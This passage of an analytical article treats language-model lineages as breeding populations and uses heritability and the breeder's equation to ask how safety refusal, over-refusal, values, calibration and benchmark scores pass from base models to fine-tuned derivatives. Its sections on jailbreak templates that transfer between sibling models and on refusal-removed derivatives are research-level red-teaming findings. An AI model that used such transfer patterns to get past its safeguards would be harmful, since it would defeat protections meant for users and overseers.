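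| Score | Llama, as published (8 models) | Llama, 7 derivatives | Qwen, 4 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 4.9 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Safe answers on cyber misuse | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless prompts | −2.6 | −2.4 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

The published Llama averages include the pretrained network from which Meta made the chat version. The third column excludes that network because it is the parent's parent. Without it, the cyber loss almost disappears.

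One of the seven remaining models, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points on harmful prompts and 29.9 on cyber misuse, close to the pretrained network's losses of 17.5 and 34.5. Its developer may have started from the pretrained network instead of the chat version, in which case the comparison uses the wrong parent. Without Aegis-SFT-DPO, the average loss on harmful prompts is 1.3 points, and the derivatives are 4.3 points safer than their parent on cyber misuse. An error in the pedigree could therefore change whether fine-tuning appears to have made this lineage less safe.

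The derivatives also differ widely from one another. On harmful prompts, the other six Llama derivatives range from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 6.2. One that its developer had edited to remove refusals lost only 1.9. One Qwen derivative gained 18.5 points on harmful prompts but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, which looks more like a general reluctance to answer than better judgement.

Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four models, favoured those with good documentation, and chose the final set by hand to include some deliberately unsafe ones, so these figures don't describe public derivatives in general. They also can't be used to estimate heritability, because subtracting the parent's score from the derivative's removes the differences between parents.

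Han and Takahashi also looked at what might carry refusal from a parent model to its derivatives. A model's *refusal direction* is a pattern in its internal activity that separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers. They measured how closely each derivative's direction matched its parent's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The match ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the Qwen models, but it was only weakly related to how much a derivative's scores fell. Two Qwen derivatives kept their direction almost unchanged, yet their averages over the four scores fell by 10 and 14 points.

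### Descent or one developer's habits

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open chat models on four benchmarks and collected over 7 million answers. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates had a correlation of −0.03 across models, which is further evidence against a single liability behind both.

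One study found that rates of needless refusals and unsafe answers are more stable within model families than between them. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of needless refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful statements, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models kept a low rate of needless refusals from one generation to the next. The statistical support is weak because each family has few generations. A test comparing the variance between families with the variance within them gave p = 0.07 for needless refusals and p = 0.14 for unsafe answers, both above the usual 5% threshold.

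Even if the pattern is real, it is unlikely to come from inherited weights. Meta pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3 separately, so Llama 3 did not start from Llama 2's weights. Meta had similar aims and methods for both models, which geneticists would class as shared environment. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly attribute the stability mainly to the developers' training objectives after pretraining.

The same data also include two closely related models that behave very differently. DeepSeek made its R1 model of 7 billion weights by distilling onto a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, so its weights make it a close relative of Qwen-2.5-7B. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound riskier than they are, the Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the toxic prompts and the DeepSeek model to 29.71%. This is only one pair, and the two judging programs often disagreed about which answers were unsafe. But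 these relatives from different developers differ by nearly 30 points, while unrelated Llama models from one developer have near-identical rates, which suggests that the training recipe matters more than descent here. The family pattern is therefore a reason to expect Meta's next chat model to be cautious, but a weak reason to expect caution from another developer's derivative of it.

### Which jailbreaks get through

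The base model matters much more in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where all 150 models had the same safety training. The correlations given earlier (0.984 for the same base, 0.811 for only the same pretraining data and 0.779 for neither) are not heritabilities, because the same prompts tend to be hard to refuse for any two models. However, one can remove this shared part of the correlation.

If failure rates vary about equally across prompts in every model, 0.779 is the share of the variance due to the prompts, and the other 0.221 is specific to each model.

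| Source of the model-specific pattern | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.032 | 14% |
| The particular pretraining run | 0.173 | 78% |
| Seed of the safety training | 0.016 | 7% |

A derivative inherits the first two, so about 93% of the pattern of which prompts get through is inherited. For how often prompts get through, the share was 81%. The 93% figure is the closest the literature has come to a broad-sense heritability of refusal, but it covers only that pattern and only one safety recipe.

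In tests by Chang and colleagues, jailbreaks transferred more often between siblings from the same base model than between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, which matters to people who test models for weaknesses. They tested 91 templates, which are standard wrapper texts placed around a harmful request. The most effective template against one model was also the most effective against its sibling in 67% of cases, compared with 27% for a model from another run. Single prompts that succeeded at least nine times in ten against one model did so against its sibling 75% of the time, and against a model from another run 61% of the time.

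A model's pattern of failures identified its sibling among models from all 75 bases every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. The effect persisted when Chang and colleagues retrained three of the bases on other public safety examples. Models from the same base again agreed more than models from different runs, by 0.178 compared with 0.175 before. This shows that the base affects which failures models share under either dataset. It does not show whether a weakness seen after one kind of safety training persists after the other, and Chang and colleagues do not claim that it does.

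A parent's refusal rate can also fail to predict how much refusal its offspring will keep. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two copies of a partly pretrained OLMo model with 1 billion weights. One copy was trained further on ordinary web text and the other on safety material, in each case for about 1% of total pretraining. After the same instruction tuning, the copies differed by about a point on refusal, general ability and instruction following, and the safety copy was never ahead. Both then went through another identical stage of training, run with three seeds. Both lost some of their refusals, but the safety copy lost fewer. In breeding terms, the two parents had about the same trait value but different breeding values, at least for offspring made with that recipe.

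### Values

Tests of values often need a model that can answer questions, so base models are hard to score. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) instead compares the probabilities a model gives to two prewritten endings for each scenario about animal welfare. The model doesn't have to follow instructions, so parent and offspring get scores on the same scale.

The researchers fine-tuned two base models, a Llama with 1 billion weights and a Mistral with 7 billion, on sets of 100 passages. For each of ten features of language, one set contained the feature and another lacked it. With five seeds, that made 200 derivatives, and the researchers also scored each unmodified base. This design can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the seed and shows whether the two bases respond alike. Two bases are too few to estimate well how much of the variation in values comes from the base. Ten or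 more bases fine-tuned on one set of passages would give a usable parent–offspring slope. Other researchers could apply the same method to political or moral questions by writing different pairs of endings.

Persona studies have a similar limit. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either healthy or self-defeating choices. Both models trained on the self-defeating choices gave more depressive answers on a standard questionnaire for depression symptoms. Their responses to neutral prompts also changed, so the effect was not confined to situations like those in the training data. These results measure the effect of a recipe. Both families moved in the same direction, which is mild evidence against a strong interaction between base and recipe. Itzhak and colleagues' swap of instruction data,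 described earlier, is a more direct test of base against recipe, but it measured cognitive biases, not values.

An inherited value is only possible if models differ in their values to begin with, and questionnaire scores can exaggerate the differences. A model may simply prefer high numbers on any scale. If its derivative has the same habit, a tester might conclude that it had inherited a strong opinion on every topic. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had models rate words repeatedly and divided the variance of the ratings into four parts:

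- differences between words on which the models agree
- a constant offset for each model, such as a habit of rating high
- each model's own reactions to particular words
- the remainder, which includes variation between repeated ratings

The third part averaged 16.9% of the variance, more than chance would produce. The researchers did not compare parents with offspring, so this figure is not a heritability. It is the amount of genuine individuality that descent could help explain. With a pedigree, a researcher could split it into a part that siblings share and a part that they don't. The same method would improve studies of political or moral values, where the offset could easily be mistaken for an opinion.

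### Calibration

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy closely and that later training weakened the match. Hu and colleagues' more recent comparison of Llama models before and after instruction tuning, discussed under merging, belongs to the same line of work. Since that study follows a single base into its tuned and merged versions, it tells us about departure from additivity in one lineage. (Al Hasan and Biswas also write of "calibration", but they mean the balance between refusing and complying.)

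Calibration needs more care than the other three traits because it depends on both confidence and accuracy, which could have different causes. The training recipe could set a model's confidence while the base model determines its accuracy. Hu and colleagues' tuned Llama answered 29.1% of the GPQA questions correctly, with an average gap of 32 points between its confidence and its accuracy. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 61%.

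In a hypothetical example, three base models answer 40%, 50% and 60% of a test correctly, and each model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy. A developer fine-tunes all three with a recipe that leaves accuracy unchanged and raises average confidence to 85%. The derivatives' confidence then exceeds their accuracy by 45, 35 and 25 points. An analysis of variance would attribute all the variation in these gaps to the base models, for a broad-sense heritability of 1. But the base models all had a gap of zero, so their calibration can't be used to predict that of their derivatives. The gaps differ only because the derivatives inherited different accuracies from their base models.

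A tester can avoid this confusion by recording average confidence and accuracy separately for parents and offspring, then regressing offspring confidence on parent confidence and offspring accuracy on parent accuracy. The results might well differ for distilled models. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can copy the teacher's confidence directly. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose must infer those probabilities from many examples, so it should copy the teacher's confidence less reliably.

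### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have the largest samples, because Hugging Face published results for thousands of public models on a common leaderboard. Tamura and colleagues used these results to test whether a model's relatives predict its score. Their simplest method, lineage averaging, estimates a model's result on each question by averaging the results of the models it was fine-tuned or merged from. A second method fits a short list of numbers to every model and every question, penalising large differences between the lists of parent and offspring models, and uses the lists to compute the chance of a correct answer. Like BLUP, it combines a model's own results with those of its relatives. For comparison, they trained a neural network that was given each model's architecture, size and type but not its parents.

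The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall performance.

| Method | Relatives of Qwen2.5-7B (18 test models) | Public models of all kinds (200 test models) |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Model and question lists with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Network without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The Qwen column comes from 143 models, with 105 used for training, 20 for tuning the settings and 18 for testing. With so few test models, a correlation of 0.719 has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.89, and the true value behind a correlation of 0.367 could easily be zero. The lineage penalty is not the only reason the second method succeeds, because that method can also learn from the results of unrelated models.

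Lineage averaging did better in the mixed collection than among the Qwen relatives, probably in part because parents in the mixed collection vary more, and large, strong models tend to have large, strong offspring. Size and design are constant within one lineage, so relatives look less informative. As with milk yield, the result depends on the reference population. The correlation in the mixed collection also includes resemblance due to size alone, which a developer could predict without a pedigree.

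Some skills seem to run in families more than others. Among the Qwen relatives, lineage averaging had a correlation of 0.612 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 0.433 on the science questions of GPQA. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, its correlation was only 0.175, while the method with the lineage penalty reached 0.702. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following a lot and specialised knowledge much less. This is plausible because many fine-tuning recipes aim to change instruction following, but with 18 test models the difference between 0.612 and 0.175 could be due to chance.

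A parent's overall score also does not show which problems its derivatives will learn to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examines several reinforcement-learning runs on each of two base models. For each problem, a run's gain is its success rate minus the base model's. The researchers held out one run at a time and tried to predict its gains from an existing derivative of the same base, made by a different method. The correlation was 0.52 for one base and 0.34 for the other.

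Part of that agreement was an artefact of measuring both gains against the same base model results. If the base model's measured success rate on a problem is too low by chance, both derivatives appear to gain more than they did. When the researchers used separate tests of the base model for each derivative, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. The existing derivative was still the best predictor. The best measure they could compute from the base alone reached 0.28 and 0.16, and a larger model's success rate on the same problems reached 0.28 and 0.21. Existing offspring therefore provide information about the next one that the parent's own results lack, as in a progeny test, but for each problem separately. The researchers recommend running a few dozen attempts per problem on the base and one derivative, then ranking the problems by that derivative's gain.

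PhyloLM, which Yax and colleagues published in 2025, builds family trees of language models from their outputs and uses the distances between models to predict their benchmark scores. According to the paper *LLM DNA*, PhyloLM compares how often models produce each possible next token, using a distance measure that population geneticists apply to allele frequencies. If two models split text into tokens differently, it compares only the first four characters of each token. Accurate predictions show that models with similar outputs have similar scores, but they don't show whether the similarity comes from descent, size or shared training data.

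In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts into a short list of numbers. They trained a classifier on these lists to recognise related pairs among 305 models. Given one related and one unrelated pair, it would score the related pair higher about 99% of the time, more often than PhyloLM. Fine-tuned models had lists close to those of their base models, and the distance grew as a Llama model trained on more mathematics data. Wu and colleagues call this closeness "inheritance", but it follows from their definition, which requires models with similar answers to have similar lists. Two models could be close overall and still differ sharply in refusal, as the DeepSeek and Qwen pair does.

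### What each result supports

| Trait | Source | Parents and derivatives | Statistic | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | 2 parents, 150 derivatives | Unsafe answers rose in all 4 pairings; up to 0.09 between seeds | Mean change and error variance for two datasets |
| Refusal | Han and Takahashi | 2 parents, 11 public derivatives | Safety loss of 3.1 points for Llama and gain of 0.7 for Qwen | Mean change in a hand-picked sample |
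| Refusal | Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 models grouped by family | Family differences with p = 0.07 and 0.14 | Weak evidence that one developer's models are alike |
| Refusal | Chang and colleagues | 75 bases, 150 derivatives | Base accounts for 81% of the variance in failure rate and about 93% of the model-specific pattern | Close to H², for one safety recipe |
| Refusal | *Similar Models Learn Differently* | 2 branches of one base | Equal refusal at first, unequal loss later | A parent's score can miss its breeding value |
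| Values | *Assert, don't describe* | 2 bases, 200 derivatives | Stance on animal welfare, scored against the base | Effects of text and seed, not a slope |
| Values | *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* | 2 model families, healthy and depressive versions | Same direction of change in both | Effect of a recipe |
| Values | Kriegmair and Wulff | No pedigree | 16.9% of rating variance is individual to a model | Differences exist that models might inherit |
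| Calibration | Hu and colleagues | 1 base, its tuned version and merges | Gap of 0.320 when tuned, 0.065 when merged | Departure from additivity in one lineage |
| Benchmark scores | Tamura and colleagues | 143 relatives of one base; 2,934 mixed models | Correlations of 0.37 and 0.52 from averaging relatives | Resemblance between relatives, including effects of size and recipe |
| Benchmark scores | *What Will Post-Training Fix?* | 2 bases, several runs each | Correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 between siblings' gains | Siblings help to predict which problems improve |
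| Benchmark scores | Wu and colleagues | 305 models | Related pairs recognised with 99% accuracy in ranking | Detection of kinship, not prediction of a trait |

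## The breeder's equation and the choice of parent models

Breeders estimate heritability mainly to predict how much they will gain by choosing parents. A developer who picks one base model over another is similarly betting that a better parent will give better derivatives. The breeder's equation estimates the gain from the regression slope and a measure of how far the chosen parents differ from the other candidates.

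### From the regression line to R = h²S

The line that relates offspring to parents is

O = μ_O + b(P − μ_P)

Here P is a parent's score, O is the average score to expect from its offspring, and μ_P is the mean of all candidate parents. μ_O is the mean the offspring would have if every candidate had the same number of them. Now average the equation over the chosen parents only. The average of P − μ_P is the *selection differential*, S, and the average of O − μ_O is the *response to selection*, R, so R = bS. In animals that mate at random, the slope on the average of the two parents is h², which gives the breeder's equation:

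R = h²S

According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, Lush popularised the breeder's equation in 1937, and parts of it appear in Pearson's work of 1903.

The Dutch cows described at the start had an h² of 0.41 for milk yield and a standard deviation of 1,165 kg. If yields follow a bell curve, the best 10% of cows average about 2,040 kg above the mean. A farmer who breeds them to average bulls gets half the full response, because only one of the two parents is better than average. The daughters should therefore give about 420 kg more than average.

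Clones also inherit gene interactions, so their equation is R = H²S. For fine-tuned models the multiplier is the measured parent–offspring slope b, and the resulting equation, R = bS, doesn't depend on any theory about what the weights contain.

If two parents contribute unequally, each needs its own slope, and R = b₁S₁ + b₂S₂. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example using bristle number in fruit flies, where the slope of sons on fathers was 0.13 and on mothers 0.39. If a breeder picks fathers with two bristles more than average and mothers with one fewer, the sons should have 0.13 fewer than average, even though their parents' average is above the mean. A tester could estimate separate slopes for the teacher and the starting model of a distilled student.

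A breeder can also use the equation to estimate heritability from the results of selection. This estimate, called *realized heritability*, is R / S, the observed response divided by the selection differential. If selection lasts several generations, the breeder divides the total response by the total differential. The calculation requires a control group of offspring from unselected parents, raised at the same time, because better feed would otherwise look like a response to selection. The control group is even more important for models, since a training recipe can lower the refusal rate of every family at once.

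### Choosing the two strictest parents

In the invented example of five parents, refusal rates ran from 0.60 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.80, the offspring averaged 0.61, and the slope was 0.56. Suppose developers use only the parents at 0.90 and 1.00, which average 0.95. Then S = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and R = 0.56 × 0.15 = 0.084, so the predicted offspring mean is 0.61 + 0.084 = 0.694. The offspring of those two parents averaged 0.66 and 0.72, or 0.69 together, so the realized heritability is (0.69 − 0.61) / 0.15 = 0.53.

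The slope was estimated from the same five families, so the close match shows only that these families lie near a straight line. To test whether the equation can forecast, one would estimate the slope on some base models and predict the derivatives of others.

The response to selection is added to 0.61, the offspring mean without selection. A developer who instead added it to the parents' mean of 0.80 would expect the derivatives of the two strict parents to refuse 88% of the prompts. Choosing strict parents recovered 8 of the 19 percentage points that the recipes removed.

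### Who does the selecting

On a farm, one person decides which cows to breed. With public models, thousands of developers each choose a parent for their own reasons, such as its size, licence or benchmark scores. Leaderboards steer them by ranking the candidates, and download counts steer them by showing what other people use. The combined effect still has a selection differential, which weights each base model by its number of derivatives:

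S = cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a base model's trait score, w is its number of derivatives, and w̄ is the average of w over all candidates. The formula equals the mean trait score weighted by w, minus the unweighted mean. It holds whether or not anyone considered the trait when choosing a base model.

The next table applies it to the five parents. In each row the developers make 20 derivatives in total.

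| Derivatives of the parents at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 | S | R | Predicted offspring mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0.150 | 0.084 | 0.694 | 0.690 |
| 0, 0, 0, 18, 2 | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.672 | 0.666 |
| 12, 4, 2, 1, 1 | −0.125 | −0.070 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

In the third row, the shortlist contains the same two strict parents as in the second, but most developers choose the less strict one, so counting the two parents equally would overstate S by 0.04. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example with a larger discrepancy. Of five selected animals, the best leaves one offspring and the two worst leave five each. Counting the animals equally gives S = 7 and weighting them by offspring gives 4.7, so the unweighted figure overestimates the response by about 50%.

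In the last row, developers prefer lenient parents, and the average derivative's refusal rate is 7 points lower than it would be if they had chosen parents evenly. Someone who compared only the average parent with the average derivative would see a 26-point fall and might attribute all of it to fine-tuning.

The most popular parent in Qiu and colleagues' collection accounted for 28 of the 383 parent–offspring links. If its refusal rate were 20 points below the average candidate's, that parent alone would lower S by about 1.5 points.

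The candidates should include base models that nobody fine-tuned, which have w = 0. A pedigree built by tracing derivatives back to their parents leaves these models out. For the second row of the table, such a pedigree would contain only the two strict parents, with ten derivatives each, and S would appear to be zero.

Download counts are a poor substitute for w, since people also download models just to run them. A tester who has leaderboard scores and download counts for every candidate can still calculate a differential for each. A base model that ranks high and has many downloads but few derivatives affects what people use today more than what the next generation inherits.

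### How much a careful choice can gain

S depends on how much the candidates vary as well as on how strict the choice is. Breeders therefore often divide S by the standard deviation of the trait, which gives the *selection intensity*, i. For a trait that follows a bell curve, keeping the top 25% gives an intensity of 1.27 and keeping the top 5% gives 2.06. The breeder's equation then takes a form that separates the decisions a breeder can make:

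response = intensity × accuracy × standard deviation of breeding values

Accuracy has the same meaning as in the progeny test, whatever score the breeder uses.

A large lead on a noisy test predicts less improvement in the next generation than its size suggests. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* simulates 20 individuals with a heritability of 0.1 and selects the top five, first on one measurement each and then on the average of five measurements each. With one measurement, the chosen five lead the average by 11.2 units, and the expected response is 1.1. With five measurements, the lead shrinks to 5.4, but the expected response rises to 1.5. A leaderboard with few questions could mislead developers in the same way, because luck accounts for a good deal of the apparent gap between its top models and the rest.

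Testing each candidate more thoroughly also leaves less effort for testing more candidates. In the invented crossed experiment, the bases had a variance of 56, so the standard deviation of their breeding values is about 7.5 points of refusal. Suppose a developer can do about ten fine-tuning runs and will adopt the single best base. The best of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85.

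| Plan | Intensity | Accuracy | Expected gain in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bases, one run each on one common dataset | 1.54 | 0.92 | 10.6 points |
| Three bases, one run each on three common datasets | 0.85 | 0.97 | 6.1 points |

With components like these, the developer should test more bases. Repetition becomes more valuable as the share of variance due to the base falls.

Animal breeders also have to account for time, because a progeny test delays the next generation. In an example from *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a trait has a heritability of 0.25, and fathers breed at 1.5 years if chosen on their own records or at 2.5 years if chosen on their offspring. At equal selection intensity, the progeny test gives faster yearly progress only if each father has more than 12 tested offspring. The delay would matter much less for base models.

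### Choosing for benchmarks and changing refusal

Developers often choose a base for its benchmark scores and don't measure refusal until later, if at all. The breeder's equation for this case uses the slope of one trait in the offspring on the other trait in the parents:

R_refusal = cov(parent's benchmark, offspring's refusal) / V_benchmark × S_benchmark

Geneticists call R_refusal a *correlated response*. The next table adds invented benchmark scores to the five parents.

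| Parent's benchmark score | Parent's refusal rate | Offspring's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The benchmark deviations from the mean of 60 are 10, 0, 5, −10 and −5, and their squares add up to 250. The products of these deviations and the offspring's refusal deviations add up to −2.05, so the slope is −2.05/250 = −0.0082 per benchmark point. If developers use only the two bases with the best benchmark scores, 70 and 65, then S is 7.5 points and the predicted change in refusal is −0.06, which means the derivatives should refuse about 55% of the prompts. The two families actually averaged 56.5%. This was 4.5 points lower than if developers had used all the bases equally, although no developer had considered refusal when choosing a base.

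This response depends on the genetic correlation between the two traits, which covers only what the bases pass on, so a correlation among the parents is not enough to cause it. Suppose some bases come with a system prompt that makes them better at the benchmark and less likely to refuse, and testers leave the prompt on. The two scores would be correlated among the parents, but derivatives tested without the prompt would inherit neither effect.

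In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published a form of the equation that keeps the two correlations apart. For two traits it is

R₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
R₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the variances of breeding values for the two traits, and G₁₂ is their covariance. β₁ and β₂, the *selection gradients*, are the slopes from a multiple regression of relative offspring number (w / w̄) on both traits. Each gradient measures the preference for one trait with the other held constant. The gradients would show whether developers avoid base models that refuse a lot or simply prefer high benchmark scores.

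Suppose the variance of breeding values is 80 for a benchmark and 50 for refusal, both in squared percentage points, and the genetic correlation is −0.4. The covariance is then −0.4 × √(80 × 50), or about −25. If one extra benchmark point raises a base's expected number of derivatives by 10% of the average and refusal has no influence, β₁ is 0.10 and β₂ is 0. The benchmark mean of the next generation rises by 8 points and mean refusal falls by 2.5. To keep refusal steady, developers would also need to favour bases that refuse more, so that β₂ is about 0.05. The benchmark gain would then be 6.7 points, which is 1.3 points smaller.

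The correlation of −0.4 is invented, and the real one could be positive or negative. A tester could estimate it from a crossed experiment by scoring every derivative on both traits, averaging the scores for each base model, and correlating those averages after subtracting the part due to noise.

### An evolutionary search designed like a herd

Computer scientists used the breeder's equation long before there were public families of language models. A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by keeping a population of candidates, scoring them, and combining the better ones into new candidates. In 1993 Heinz Mühlenbein and Dirk Schlierkamp-Voosen introduced the *breeder genetic algorithm*, which chooses parents as a livestock breeder does, by keeping only a top fraction of the population. They used the breeder's equation to predict how fast the candidates' scores would improve, with the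 regression of offspring on parents as the heritability.

For example, suppose each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones, scored by its number of ones. A random population has a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Keeping the best half gives a selection intensity of 0.80, so S = 4. For each position in a new string, the algorithm copies the value from one of two parents at random. On average the new string scores halfway between its parents, so the heritability is 1 and the mean is predicted to rise to 54.

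The gains shrink as the strings become more alike. If a share p of all positions are ones, the standard deviation is √(100p(1 − p)), which is 5 at the start but only 3 when the mean reaches 90. The population therefore takes about (π/2) × √100 / 0.80, or 20 generations, to reach all ones. A string four times as long would take twice as many. These figures assume a large population in which the positions vary independently.

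Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen reported that their algorithm outperformed other genetic algorithms. The prediction is easier for them than for a developer of language models because they write the rule of inheritance and can score any candidate exactly. A comparable program for models would repeatedly merge the best members of a population. Its designers could check the equation at every step, although merged models differ from the midpoint between their parents far more than these strings do.

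### An image generator trained on its own pictures

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, applied the breeder's equation directly to generative AI. They started with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise in steps. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on a set of real pictures and had it generate one new picture for each prompt. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the new pictures, and continued this way for six rounds. They used four sets of 391 to 1,008 pictures, of Pokémon, celebrities, butterflies and handwriting-style illustrations. Picture quality began to decline in the third round, and two or three rounds later the pictures were unrecognisable.

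The *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each step, mattered more than any other setting. At a high scale of 7.5, colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread. At 1.0, the pictures blurred until no structure was left. Intermediate scales slowed the damage, and the best value was 2.5 for two of the sets and 1.5 for the other two.

Yoon and colleagues treat the pictures from one round, rather than the models, as a population and the next round's pictures as their offspring. Every model in the chain starts from the same weights, so the models are siblings by weights, and anything inherited from one round to the next passes through the pictures, as in distillation. The trait is the amount of fine detail in a picture, which they calculate from its high-frequency Fourier components. They represent the guidance scale as selection that discards the fraction r₁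 of pictures with the least detail and the fraction r₂ with the most.

Their theorem then follows in a few steps:

1. The trait has a normal distribution, and its variance is V_P = V_G + V_E, with V_E the same in every round.
2. The mean of the kept pictures differs from the overall mean by c₁ standard deviations, and their variance is c₂V_P. Both constants depend only on r₁ and r₂, and c₂ is below 1.
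3. The genetic variance of the next round equals the variance of the kept pictures, so the new V_P is c₂ times the old one plus V_E. It settles at V_E / (1 − c₂).
4. Heritability, V_G / V_P, therefore settles at c₂.
5. The breeder's equation gives a change in the mean of c₂ × c₁ × √V_P, which settles at c₁c₂σ_E / √(1 − c₂) per round, where σ_E is the square root of V_E.

Earlier theories of such chains mostly predicted a loss of variety. This one predicts that the mean drifts steadily while the variance stays above zero, which fits how pictures become harsher or blurrier with every round.

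Yoon and colleagues chose the fractions to make the calculated means follow the measured ones. The main text describes the high guidance scale as keeping the top 5% of pictures, the middle one as keeping 50% with a slight preference for detail, and the low one as keeping the bottom 30%. The appendix gives exact fractions, but it lists the high and low scales in the reverse order, and its middle pair of fractions keeps 41% rather than 50%. The next table uses the appendix's fractions in the main text's order, and its last three columns follow from the theorem.

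| Guidance scale | Pictures kept, ranked from least to most detail | Lead of kept pictures, in standard deviations | Settled heritability, c₂ | Change in mean per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 95% to 99.98% | +2.06 | 0.13 | +0.28 σ_E |
| 2.5 | 50% to 91% | +0.58 | 0.14 | +0.08 σ_E |
| 1.0 | 2.5% to 32.5% | −1.00 | 0.15 | −0.17 σ_E |

The heritabilities of 0.13 to 0.15 come entirely from step 3 and the chosen fractions. Nobody compared parent pictures with their offspring, and every generated picture went into the next round's training set. The fractions describe the shift in output caused by the guidance scale as if a breeder had produced it by selecting pictures.

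Step 3 is also hard to reconcile with step 5. It passes on all of the variance among the kept pictures, including the environmental part, as if each offspring copied its parent's trait value. The offspring mean would then equal the mean of the kept pictures, and the response would be S, not h²S. In the usual account of clones, only the genetic part of a parent's lead and of the variance passes on, so without mutation the genetic variance and the drift would both shrink towards zero.

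The value of σ_E is an assumption as well. Yoon and colleagues set it at 0.25 and used the standard deviation among the original pictures, 0.056, as the genetic part alone. With these values and the low-scale fractions, the formulas give a negative mean by the second round. The trait is a sum of squared magnitudes and can't be negative, so Yoon and colleagues may have rescaled it before fitting. Because each curve has two free fractions and σ_E is also free, a good fit over six rounds is only modest evidence for the mechanism.

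The analogy did lead them to a remedy, which they compare to mutation. They randomly drop 20% of the text prompts during fine-tuning and lower the guidance scale from step to step while generating a picture. They model this by adding a mutation variance to the denominator of heritability, which reduces the response, and by softening the selection cut-offs. In practice, the pictures kept a similar quality for 12 rounds, whereas those made with the best fixed scale had deteriorated by then.

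A direct estimate of heritability would need little extra work, because each prompt produces one picture per round. One could regress the detail in each picture on the detail in the previous round's picture for the same prompt, then compare the slope with the 0.13 to 0.15 that the theorem implies. The prompt would be a shared environment, since a prompt for a spiky creature calls for fine detail in every round. Generating several pictures per prompt, and training separate copies of the model on different pictures, would help separate the prompt's effect from inheritance.

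## When the breeder's equation gives wrong predictions

For the five invented parents, the breeder's equation predicted the offspring's mean to within half a percentage point. It often does much worse with real animals. Biologists who applied it to wild populations have predicted changes that never came, and in breeding experiments the response to selection has sometimes stalled or gone in the opposite direction. The causes are mostly known, and several could also mislead a developer choosing a base model.

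### Heritable traits that did not evolve

Red deer stags with large antlers father more calves. Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002), in *Antler size in red deer*, estimated the heritability of antler mass in a wild population at 0.33 and the selection gradient at 0.44. That gradient means a stag with antlers one standard deviation above average had about 44% more offspring than average. Multiplying the two figures gives a predicted gain of 0.15 standard deviations per generation. Hinds have no antlers, so selection acts only on fathers, which halves the predicted gain to about 0.07. Antler size showed no response to this selection over nearly 30 years.

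Three or four generations at that rate add up to only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the flat trend is weak evidence by itself. Kruuk and colleagues also report a more telling result: stags with larger antlers had more calves, but there was no sign that stags with high breeding values for antler size did.

Juha Merilä, Ben Sheldon and Loeske Kruuk reviewed many similar cases in 2001, and biologists now call the pattern the "paradox of stasis". According to *The stagnation paradox*, the explanations they considered included biological causes, fluctuations over time and sampling error.

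*The prediction of adaptive evolution* (Morrissey, Parker and colleagues, 2012) examined Soay sheep on St Kilda, a group of Scottish islands where researchers have tracked individual animals since 1985. Heavier sheep left more lambs, and weight had a heritability of about 0.08, so the breeder's equation predicted a gain of 0.57 kg per generation (standard error 0.25). But the sheep became smaller during the study.

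The equation can also predict the right direction of genetic change but overestimate its size. Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) found this in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, which followed the number of eggs per clutch in neighbouring populations of great tits.

### Breeding experiments that went wrong

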